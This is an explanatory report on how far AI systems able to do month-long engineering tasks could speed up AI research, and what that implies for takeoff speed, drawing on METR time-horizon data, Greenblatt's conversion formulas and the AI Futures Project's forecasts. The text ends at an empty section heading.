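# How much AI engineers with a one-month task horizon could speed up AI progress, and what that means for takeoff speed

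## What a one-month-horizon AI engineer is and how AI progress is counted

A one-month-horizon AI engineer is an AI system that completes about half of the software and machine-learning tasks that take a skilled person one working month, or roughly 167 hours. Forecasters use it as a marker on the way to AI that develops AI. Much of the work at an AI company is engineering, such as writing training code, building tools to run experiments and tracking down faults. A system that could take on a month of such work at a time would give the company much more labor. It is harder to tell how much faster the company's AI would then improve, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas and train the finished model, and judgment about which ideas to test.

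AI systems are already an integral part of research at the leading companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers take this as a sign that fully automated AI research and development (R&D) is coming, while others expect much less. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same words for different quantities.

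### Estimating a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests what AI models can do, developed the time horizon. An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, is useful for a few years at most before models score near the top, and a score on one benchmark can't be converted into a score on another. Human working time provides a common scale, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rates every task by how long it takes a person and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

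The researchers began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 were software tasks of one minute to thirty hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix the faulty input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster.

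METR then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time instead. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, explained in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* on AXRP that some people take many times longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. METR chose people with relevant skills so that the figure would correspond to real-world work. It left out failed human attempts, although Rein granted that a competent person's failure is also evidence that a task is hard. Making good use of the failures would have required many more attempts.

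Next came the models. Each one tried each task about eight times, with software that let it act on a computer, and METR scored every try as a success or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves. The last step is to fit a curve to the results of each model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The input is zero when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The estimated horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

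A "one-month horizon" refers to tasks that would take a person a month. The AI may need far less time or, in principle, more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization posts new results, defines the horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the AI will succeed at the stated rate. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter. If the same ratio held at one month, the AI would reach 80% only on tasks of about 28 to 42 hours, which is closer to a working week.

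A time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's January note on the limits of the measure (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Some increases in horizon are also harder to achieve than others of the same proportion. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and showed that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

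### Why one month

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing one month as a milestone. The first is that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed in 2023 to grade artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how long people are given to do the same task. In his scheme, a "one-month AGI" does better than most knowledgeable people who have a month for the task, and Ngo argued that it would have to surpass people at building large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. The second is that a new employee needs about a month to learn how a company works before producing much of value. An AI that can sustain a month of work might learn its surroundings in the same way, and could then handle tasks that depend on that knowledge.

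A one-month engineer is weaker than Ngo's AGI because its horizon covers only software and research tasks, and it has to succeed at them only half the time rather than beat most experts. Kwa and colleagues still could not rule out that a system at this level would transform society.

Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings. The 2025 paper's central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029, with 2027 or even late 2026 possible if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. The longest task in the suite took a person thirty hours, so METR could not then directly test a horizon close to a month. METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but the models have also improved quickly, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November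 that AI R&D abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Four measures of speed-up

The time horizon describes what an AI can do, not how fast AI is progressing. A claim that AI has made development "three times faster" could refer to any of four things.

The engineering speed-up is how many times faster human engineers would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. It measures results and can differ a good deal from the time saved on a given task. METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, and the median participant reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One plausible explanation is that people use AI for many jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the trouble. The amount of code a company writes is an even looser guide to the speed-up, because work other than coding can be the bottleneck. Kwa (2026)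 considers this possibility in an analysis of Anthropic.

Labor uplift is the same measure for all research labor, which includes choosing experiments, designing them and interpreting the results. It will usually be smaller than the engineering speed-up. If coding fills half of a researcher's week and AI makes the coding instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before. A claim that labor uplift is 10 is therefore very strong. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

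The software speed-up is how many times faster the algorithms, data and methods behind AI improve. The overall speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve if training compute (the computing power used to train the models a company deploys) keeps growing as before.

These last two differ because capabilities also improve when companies train on more hardware. Forecasters combine both sources in one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If a company triples its training compute in a year and also makes its training methods four times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, the efficiency gain for that year would be sixteenfold, or four doublings instead of two, while training compute would still only triple.

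### From labor to overall progress

Two formulas connect labor uplift to the overall speed-up. The one for software is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics for output that depends on two inputs:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{\,a} \times \text{experiment compute}^{\,1-a}$$

Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, and *a* is the weight on labor, a number between 0 and 1. If a company doubles both inputs, software progress goes twice as fast. If it doubles only labor, progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to the power *a*, which is about 1.4 when the two inputs have equal weight. Each further doubling of labor multiplies the speed by the same factor, so this formula sets no limit on how much labor alone can speed up progress, whereas some other formulas that economists use do.

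The other formula adds the growth in training compute back in:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = w \times \text{software speed-up} + (1 - w)$$

The weight *w* is the share of progress that comes from software. In the example above, software supplied two doublings of effective compute in the year and hardware about 1.58, so *w* was 2 out of 3.58, or 0.56. With AI's help, software supplies four doublings and the total rises from 3.58 to 5.58, so the overall speed-up is 1.56, the same as the formula gives.

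If *a* = 0.5, *w* = 0.55, and AI gives researchers a labor uplift of 4, the software speed-up is the square root of 4, or 2. The overall speed-up is then 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 = 1.55, so a year of development produces the progress that would otherwise have taken about eighteen and a half months. Other values of labor uplift, with the same *a* and *w*, give the following results.

| Labor uplift | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up |
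|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 2.01 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 5.95 |

The result is sensitive to *a*, which nobody knows with any precision. A labor uplift of 4 gives an overall speed-up of 1.28 if *a* is 0.3 and 1.90 if *a* is 0.7.

Cotra ran the calculation backwards with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), working from the overall pace of progress to the labor uplift it requires. For AI to double the overall pace, Cotra reasoned, software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, then squared it to get a labor uplift of 4 to 9. This applies only to the start of the acceleration, because faster researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner and the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guessed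 that it would need to be about 10 after several months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project likewise warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from substantially helping with its own development to far exceeding human abilities. Forecasters usually express it as a length of time, which depends on the start and end points they choose.

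Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value, to when it could perform all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years and a 25% chance that it would last less than one. Because this definition is based on what AI could do, it doesn't include the time needed for deployment. Davidson expected companies to take much longer, around ten years, to put AI that does what people intend to work across most of the economy.

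Davidson also gave odds for takeoff measured as the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI R&D alone. The chance of a takeoff in under three years then fell to 30%, and in under one year to 10%. The forecast was the same, but this measure starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to automate its own development ahead of the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, and progress would already be fast. Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence that very significantly surpasses people at nearly everything was less than a year.

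The milestones that Lifland and colleagues use come later than the one-month engineer. Their Superhuman AI Researcher is reached when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task. Measuring takeoff only between those two milestones would leave out the progress from one-month engineers to automated research, however long it took, so someone could report a takeoff of a few months after years of slower acceleration.

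Forecasters disagree about how much one-month engineers would speed up AI progress, and their views fall into three groups. Some expect engineering to get much faster but AI progress as a whole only modestly faster, with the large acceleration coming once AI R&D is fully automated. Others think automated engineers would multiply the pace of research well before full automation, because a company could run more and better experiments on the computing power it already has. Skeptics of a rapid takeoff think that limited computing power for experiments, and the work AI still cannot do, would cap the gain however much engineering labor became available.

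## The view that faster engineering gives a modest speed-up until research is fully automated

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated that AI that could usually handle a day of engineering would make overall AI progress only 10 to 20% faster. He was responding to people who expected AI to reach that level very soon and then accelerate its own development. Greenblatt agreed that such systems would change how AI companies do engineering, but he expected the much larger acceleration to come later, from AI that could take over the research itself.

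### The eight-hour engineer

Greenblatt had in mind systems that succeed about half the time at fairly self-contained engineering tasks that take up to eight hours at an AI company. He counts a task as shorter than eight hours if one in five of the company's research engineers would finish it in that time without special preparation, so the typical engineer may need longer.

Work inside a company tends to be harder for AI than test tasks, so he assumed that a system would need a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks to have an 8-hour horizon on the company's work. His figures imply a starting METR horizon of about 2.3 hours. If that doubled every 170 days, it would reach 16 hours in 1.3 years, around the beginning of 2027.

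Greenblatt guessed that an AI with an eight-hour task horizon would speed up engineering by a factor of about 2 once people had learned to work with it, and he thought a factor above 4 was unlikely. Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the work AI can't speed up limits the total gain. If AI did three quarters of an engineer's work instantly, the engineer would be at most 4 times as fast. Some of the remaining work is keeping other engineers informed, which AI helps little with. People also have to catch the AI's mistakes, and when it gets stuck on a long task, someone has to learn the problem before they can help. But AI works much faster than people, and a company can gain more by giving it more of the tasks it does well.

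In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Greenblatt specified that this speed-up covers design and meetings as well as writing code.

As a rough check, he drew a curve of the speed-up over time. It starts at 1.2, his estimate for the AI of 2025, and reaches 60 five years later with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all of a company's engineering much faster and more cheaply than its people. After 1.3 years the curve reaches 1.9, close to his guess of 2. He gave the match little weight because the 60 depends mostly on how fast the AI runs.

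### From engineering to overall progress

Greenblatt's conversion has three steps, and each one shrinks the gain. With *E* for the engineering speed-up, the first two are:

$$\text{labor uplift} = E^{0.7}$$

$$\text{software speed-up} = (\text{labor uplift})^{0.6}$$

The exponent of 0.7 reflects that engineering is most, but not all, of the labor in AI research. Doubling engineering speed therefore multiplies effective research labor by only 1.62.

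The exponent of 0.6 is the weight on labor in the Cobb-Douglas formula for software progress. The other 0.4 is the weight on experiment compute, which stays the same when engineers get faster. A labor uplift of 1.62 therefore speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.62^0.6, or about 1.34.

The last step adds the growth in training compute back in, using the weight *w*, the share of AI progress that comes from software. Greenblatt thought this share was less than 65%, and his central guess was 55%. Doubling engineering speed then speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.19 if the share is 55% and 1.22 if it is 65%, which he rounded to 1.2.

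| Engineering speed-up | Labor uplift | Software speed-up | Overall, *w* = 0.55 | Overall, *w* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 2.64 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 5.01 | 2.63 | 1.90 | 2.06 |
| 60 | 17.6 | 5.58 | 3.52 | 3.98 |

His published figure of 1.5 for a fourfold engineering speed-up uses the higher share. He described the constants as charitable to the people he was arguing against, and his own central estimate for eight-hour AIs was 1.15. His estimate for the date 1.3 years ahead was 1.1, because he expected eight-hour AIs to arrive somewhat later than that and companies to need time to adapt.

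With these constants, engineers would have to become 9 to 12 times as fast before AI progress doubled. A company could therefore greatly speed up its engineering while its models kept improving at roughly the old rate.

The conversion also shows why Greenblatt expects so much more from full automation. If AI made all research labor 60 times as fast, rather than only the engineering, the 0.7 exponent would no longer apply, the software speed-up would be 11.7 instead of 5.6, and overall progress would be about 7 or 8 times as fast. The quality of the labor matters too. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that AI could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that being mediocre at this research isn't much help. He expected full automation of AI R&D around 2030 or 2031, and his median expectation was that four or five years' worth of progress would then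 happen in a single year.

### A curve from 2025 to the superhuman coder

Greenblatt's other method skips the eight-hour engineer and interpolates between two dates. He put the overall speed-up in 2025 at 1.05, which is what the conversion gives for an engineering speed-up of 1.2. For the superhuman coder he borrowed a software speed-up of 5 from the *AI 2027* scenario, which comes to 3.6 overall if software supplies 65% of progress. The curve between them is:

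$$s(Y) = 1 + 0.05 \times \left(\frac{2.6}{0.05}\right)^{Y/5}$$

*Y* is the number of years of AI progress at the 2025 pace, and *s* is the overall speed-up. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.05 when *Y* is 0 and 3.6 when *Y* is 5. The part of the speed-up above 1 grows by a factor of about 2.2 with each year of progress, from 0.05 at the start to 0.54 after three years and 2.6 after five, so most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. When *Y* is 1.3, the overall speed-up is 1.14, very near the estimate from the conversion, though Greenblatt noted that the two methods are not fully independent because the figure of 5 is based on similar reasoning.

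So far the calculation treats each year on the calendar as one year of progress. If AI is already speeding things up, a calendar year delivers more than that, which brings the next increase forward. A differential equation captures the feedback, with *t* for calendar years:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = 1 + 0.05 \times \left(\frac{2.6}{0.05}\right)^{Y/5}$$

Its exact solution gives the calendar time needed to reach any level of progress:

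$$t = Y - \frac{5}{\ln 52}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s(Y)}{1.05}\right)$$

For the superhuman coder, at *Y* = 5, this comes to 3.4 years, which Greenblatt rounded to 3.5. AI's help along the way therefore shortens the wait by about 30%, and much of that saving comes shortly before the end. The feedback has little effect early on. After two calendar years, the overall speed-up is 1.30, compared with 1.24 without the feedback. The speed-up passes 2 only after about three years.

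Greenblatt also tried higher speed-ups. Raising the starting value from 1.05 to 1.2, or the final value from 3.6 to 8, makes the superhuman coder arrive only about another half a year earlier.

The curve has turned out too low for at least one company. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast by October 2026 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

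### Extending the curve to one month

Greenblatt applied his curve to AI engineers with an eight-hour task horizon. Extending it to one month illustrates what his assumptions would imply, but he has not made that forecast himself.

Going from a task horizon of 8 hours to one of 167 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, or just over two years at 170 days each. Adding the 1.3 years needed to reach 8 hours brings *Y* to about 3.3. The overall speed-up depends only on *Y*, so it is 1.7 at that point with or without the feedback. With the feedback, AI reaches 167 hours after 2.7 calendar years, around the middle of 2028.

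Greenblatt's curve for engineering alone gives a speed-up of about 10 times at the same point. In November 2025, Redwood Research published his view that engineers working 10 times as fast might make AI progress only around 70% faster, which is the same factor of 1.7. The conversion constants from September give a somewhat higher factor for a tenfold engineering speed-up, between 1.9 and 2.1.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

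| Assumption changed | New value | Overall speed-up at one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.7 |
| Doubling time (170 days) | 106 days | 1.3 |
| | 135 days | 1.4 |
| | 210 days | 2.3 |
| Time to superhuman coder at the 2025 pace (5 years) | 4 years | 2.4 |
| | 6 years | 1.5 |
| Speed-up at superhuman coder (3.6) | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| | 8 | 2.4 |
| Speed-up in 2025 (1.05) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Where the month-long tasks come from (an AI company) | METR's tasks | 1.5 |

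The doubling times are based on observed trends. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically and about 135 days for 2025 up to August. He later revised the 2025 figure to about three and a half months (106 days).

Faster doubling gives a smaller speed-up because the table keeps the superhuman coder five years away. If horizons grow faster, AI reaches a one-month horizon earlier in those five years, when the curve is still low. One could instead tie the superhuman coder to a particular horizon. Over five years at 170 days per doubling, the horizon on company tasks would grow to about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. If a superhuman coder needs a one-year horizon, then the one-month engineer is always two thirds of the way there, and the speed-up is 1.7 however fast horizons double. The result therefore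 depends heavily on how much AI still has to learn after it can complete month-long engineering tasks half the time.

Greenblatt has given reasons to think that full automation requires much more than a one-month task horizon. METR measures AI against good software engineers, but to replace all the engineers at an AI company, AI would have to beat the best of them at the hardest tasks. He also expects full automation to require many rarely needed skills that companies will find hard to train.

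### What could make the speed-up larger

Greenblatt gave a 15% chance that eight-hour AIs would more than double the pace of AI progress. Nearly half of that probability came from routes outside his calculation, which covers only AI doing the kind of work that employees do. AI might instead produce huge quantities of better training material, such as practice tasks that a computer can grade, and the next model might produce even better material. He was skeptical that this loop would push progress far above its trend.

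One reader objected that Greenblatt had undercounted the gains to top engineers. The reader argued that companies are shedding weaker engineers and giving more of the work to their best ones, so AI is multiplying the output of people who were already far above average. Greenblatt's measure accounts for some of this. Suppose the top tenth of engineers produce half the output, a figure the reader quoted, and AI doubles their output but does nothing for anyone else. The company then produces 1.5 times as much, the same as if every engineer became 1.5 times as fast. Letting weaker engineers go adds nothing by itself. The objection matters more if AI helps the best engineers more than Greenblatt supposed, and his figure of 2 was only a guess.

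Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's blog, doubted that an eight-hour limit would matter much. If a coordinating program could split a long project into eight-hour pieces, the AI could work through projects of any length. A third reader thought the model was too optimistic, given how little AI was helping with software engineering in practice.

The reader who proposed splitting up projects was right about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on these tasks. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep revising its work until it passes, so it can usually recover from its mistakes. Greenblatt had expected horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as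 on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. He raised his probability that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Greenblatt still expected only a moderate speed-up from this ability, because most AI research either takes a lot of resources to check or depends on judgment. The ability applies to writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description or building a well-specified internal tool, but not to choosing the experiment. When Greenblatt set AI agents to work on two very large software projects, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a research task that involved improving something already well optimized, agents with the same setup made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and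 spent a lot of time waiting for results. This was one person's informal trial, but it suggests that an AI can have a one-month horizon on some engineering tasks and be much less useful for research.

### Revised numbers in 2026

Greenblatt updated the conversion in April 2026, after Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive...*, he gave labor a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, and attributed two thirds of AI progress to software. With these values, a fourfold labor uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of about 5.3.

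These results look higher than the earlier ones mainly because they start from all research labor, not engineering alone. With the same 0.7 exponent for the step from engineering to labor, the new constants give 1.20 for a twofold engineering speed-up and 1.47 for a fourfold one, almost the same as in 2025. The weight on labor remains a large source of uncertainty. Greenblatt considered weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and a labor uplift of 4 gives 1.3 to 2.1 over that range.

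Anthropic's conversion was far more conservative. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it was seeing. To get that from Greenblatt's formula, the weight on labor would have to be about 0.25. Greenblatt doubted the figure and also doubted that the fourfold gain was a true labor uplift. His own low-confidence guess for the uplift was 1.55-fold, with 1.75-fold for engineering.

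That engineering figure already matched his prediction for the end of 2026. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he had put the engineering speed-up at Anthropic and OpenAI at 1.6 and the overall speed-up at 1.15 to 1.2. He also estimated that Anthropic's best internal model did better than the company's engineers half the time on tasks that would take them about five hours. AI was therefore getting better at engineering faster than he had expected, but his view of how much that helps overall progress had hardly changed.

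### Mistaking fast engineering for an intelligence explosion

On this view, engineering at AI companies would be much faster for roughly 1.5 to 4 years before AI R&D is fully automated. Greenblatt says that he and many others who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI, never predicted one at this stage. They expect overall progress to be perhaps 3 times as fast with superhuman coders, and far faster once AI does all the research. He predicted that many people would misread this period. With engineers working perhaps 3 times as fast, some skeptics would announce that the explosion had already happened and done no harm, and would take the modest pace of overall progress as proof that computing power or some other bottleneck had stopped it.

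He also expected people to make the opposite mistake, especially inside AI companies. Some would be so impressed by how much engineering AI could do that they would wrongly say, for more than a year, that full automation was only months away. He said it would still be reasonable at that point to be seriously concerned about the next two years, because it might be very hard to rule out that the next training run would produce something dangerous.

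Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of AI chips within a few years, which would make experiments far easier to run without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Some people call this recursive self-improvement, but Lambert prefers "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling". Lambert and Greenblatt both expect engineering to speed up much more than AI progress, but Greenblatt thinks AI will eventually take over the research too, and progress will then become several times faster.

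## The view that automated engineers multiply the pace of research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed case that fast, cheap AI engineers would speed up research several-fold while people still direct it. Its story *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might surpass people at everything. In the story, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and takes over coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, revisited the story in an August 2026 podcast, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026).

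*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the story, gives the central estimate that software progress would be 5 times as fast once a company had a "superhuman coder". Lifland told Filan that the supplement mainly explained the authors' reasoning, though it influenced how far apart the milestones fall in the story.

### The milestones of *AI 2027*

Each milestone has a software speed-up, which compares a company using AI for its research with the same company using no AI newer than 2024. The comparison assumes that the company doesn't add much computing power in either case.

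| Milestone | What the AI can do | Software speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research at a level twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | 250 |
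| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human professional | 2,000 |

The superhuman coder has to run on 5% of the company's computing power, leaving most of the chips free for research. It writes, runs and monitors experiments, while people choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master coding first because it has plentiful training data and code is easier to check than a research decision.

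If software supplies 55% of AI progress, making software progress five times as fast makes overall progress 3.2 times as fast. AI help also greatly shortens takeoff in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. They guessed that people working without AI would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With AI helping, the simulated median was about four months.

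### How engineers can save computing power

The superhuman coder is 30 times as fast as the best engineer and far more numerous, so Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that it would make coding about 100 times as fast. Research would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish and then discuss them. Research would become five times as fast only if the extra engineers got more out of the company's limited computing power.

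The largest gain comes from shorter waits between experiments. Suppose a team spends six days writing the code for an experiment and four days running it on a fifth of the company's chips. Giving that team all the chips might cut the run to 0.8 days, but the full cycle would only fall from ten days to 6.8. The team would be about 1.5 times as fast, and every other team would have no chips. Now suppose AI cuts the coding to an hour or two. Giving the team all the chips then shortens its cycle from just over four days to less than one, which makes it nearly 5 times as fast. A company could give all its chips to its most promising project for a while and then move on to the next. The chips were busy before too, but they spent much of their time on less important experiments.

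Engineers can also design smaller experiments that give nearly the same answers as large ones, or turn to research that needs few chips, such as writing elaborate software to help a model use tools. However, some questions can only be answered with large experiments.

Automated engineers could also reduce wasted computing power. They could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, including the small ones that nobody now has time to check. They could also monitor each experiment and stop it once the result is clear. Companies now commonly leave even medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching. Finally, they could rewrite the training code to get more work out of each chip. Suppose bugs spoil a tenth of the experiments, a tenth of the remaining computing power goes to runs whose outcome is already clear, and better code would get a quarter more work from each chip.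 Fixing all three problems would produce 1.54 times as many useful results from the same hardware.

Finally, the extra code makes more elaborate experiments possible, such as one that tests several variables at once or rules out other explanations that would otherwise need a second experiment. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also see a possible loss, since thousands of copies of one AI may share a blind spot that a colleague with a different background would have noticed.

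| Source of gain or loss | Estimated factor | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

The middle values here are geometric means, and their product is about 5.8, the same figure that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from their simulation. They rounded it down to 5 and called it "just a guess".

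There is some reason to think that 5.8 is too high. When they used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher, they got a speed-up of 417, found it implausible, and settled on 25, relying mostly on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, five current and former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Asked directly how much faster AI would progress, they gave answers averaging about 5, but their estimates for the separate sources of gain multiplied to about 14. People seem to overcount when they estimate the parts separately, perhaps because the parts overlap. For example, a company that has already made its experiments small has less to gain from stopping them early. If 5.8 is too high by the same proportion as the 14, the true figure is about 2.

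Kokotajlo and Lifland also answered the objection, based on Amdahl's law, that research could speed up at most tenfold if AI couldn't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time. They pointed out that an AI could more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments, even if running them took as long as before. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* replies that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can run them. If so, the example does little to support the figure for the superhuman coder.

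For engineers, a Cobb-Douglas function works better than Amdahl's law because extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher can try three versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which is best. METR (2026) used this function in a July analysis of researcher productivity at Anthropic. If coding takes half of researchers' time and they produce 8 times as much code, their labor uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing else. Under Amdahl's law, coding 8 times as fast would give only 1.8. METR's formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that researchers find valuable uses for the extra code.

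### The December 2025 model

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project expected much smaller gains before AI fully automates coding. In its new forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The coding stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, because the AI only has to match the output of the people it replaces.

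Coding and research taste enter the model in different places. Coding helps determine how many experiments the company gets through:

$$X = \big(\alpha\, C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

$$\text{research effort} = T \times X$$

*X* is the output of experiments, *C* is experiment compute after an allowance for diminishing returns, *L* is the speed of coding, and α sets the weight on compute. The median value of ρ is about −0.16. A value of zero would give the Cobb-Douglas function, but with a negative value, output levels off if coding keeps getting faster while compute stays the same. The group was very unsure about this limit, and its 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labor ran from 2 to 201 times the ordinary pace.

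Research taste, *T*, multiplies everything else in the model, so a company that gets 20% more value from each experiment by choosing better ones increases its research effort by 20%, however few chips it has. Most of a fast takeoff in the model therefore comes from improving taste, and coding matters less and less once compute becomes the bottleneck.

With Lifland's median settings, when the model came out, AI was making software progress only 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The group's median estimate was that having AI was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The model takes the square root of that number because engineers working in parallel have to coordinate and some tasks can't be split, so coding becomes 1.34 times as fast. Software progress sped up less than coding because coding is only one input to experiments and AI was not yet contributing much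 taste. The drop from 1.34 to 1.1 is what one would expect if coding had a weight of roughly a third.

The group also found mistakes in its earlier forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The old model estimated how much AI would speed up research along the way by interpolating between a starting value of 1.1 and a final value of 8.5. The halfway value should have been 1.87, but Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) later added a correction to *Timelines Forecast* saying that a bug had produced 3.06. The old model also assumed that software progress never got harder, so doubling research effort would always double the rate of progress, and it left out experiment compute. With median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those five years to AI having a smaller effect on research before that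 point, and another year to including experiment compute.

These dates are sensitive to modeling assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo said he would rather extrapolate measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, if good ones existed.

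The 1.1 figure was probably a little low, and the 1.5 in the original story was probably too high. In spring 2026, Greenblatt estimated an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.2, which implies a software speed-up of about 1.2 to 1.3 if two thirds of progress comes from software. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts toward faster progress during 2026.

### Greenblatt's case for a tenfold labor uplift

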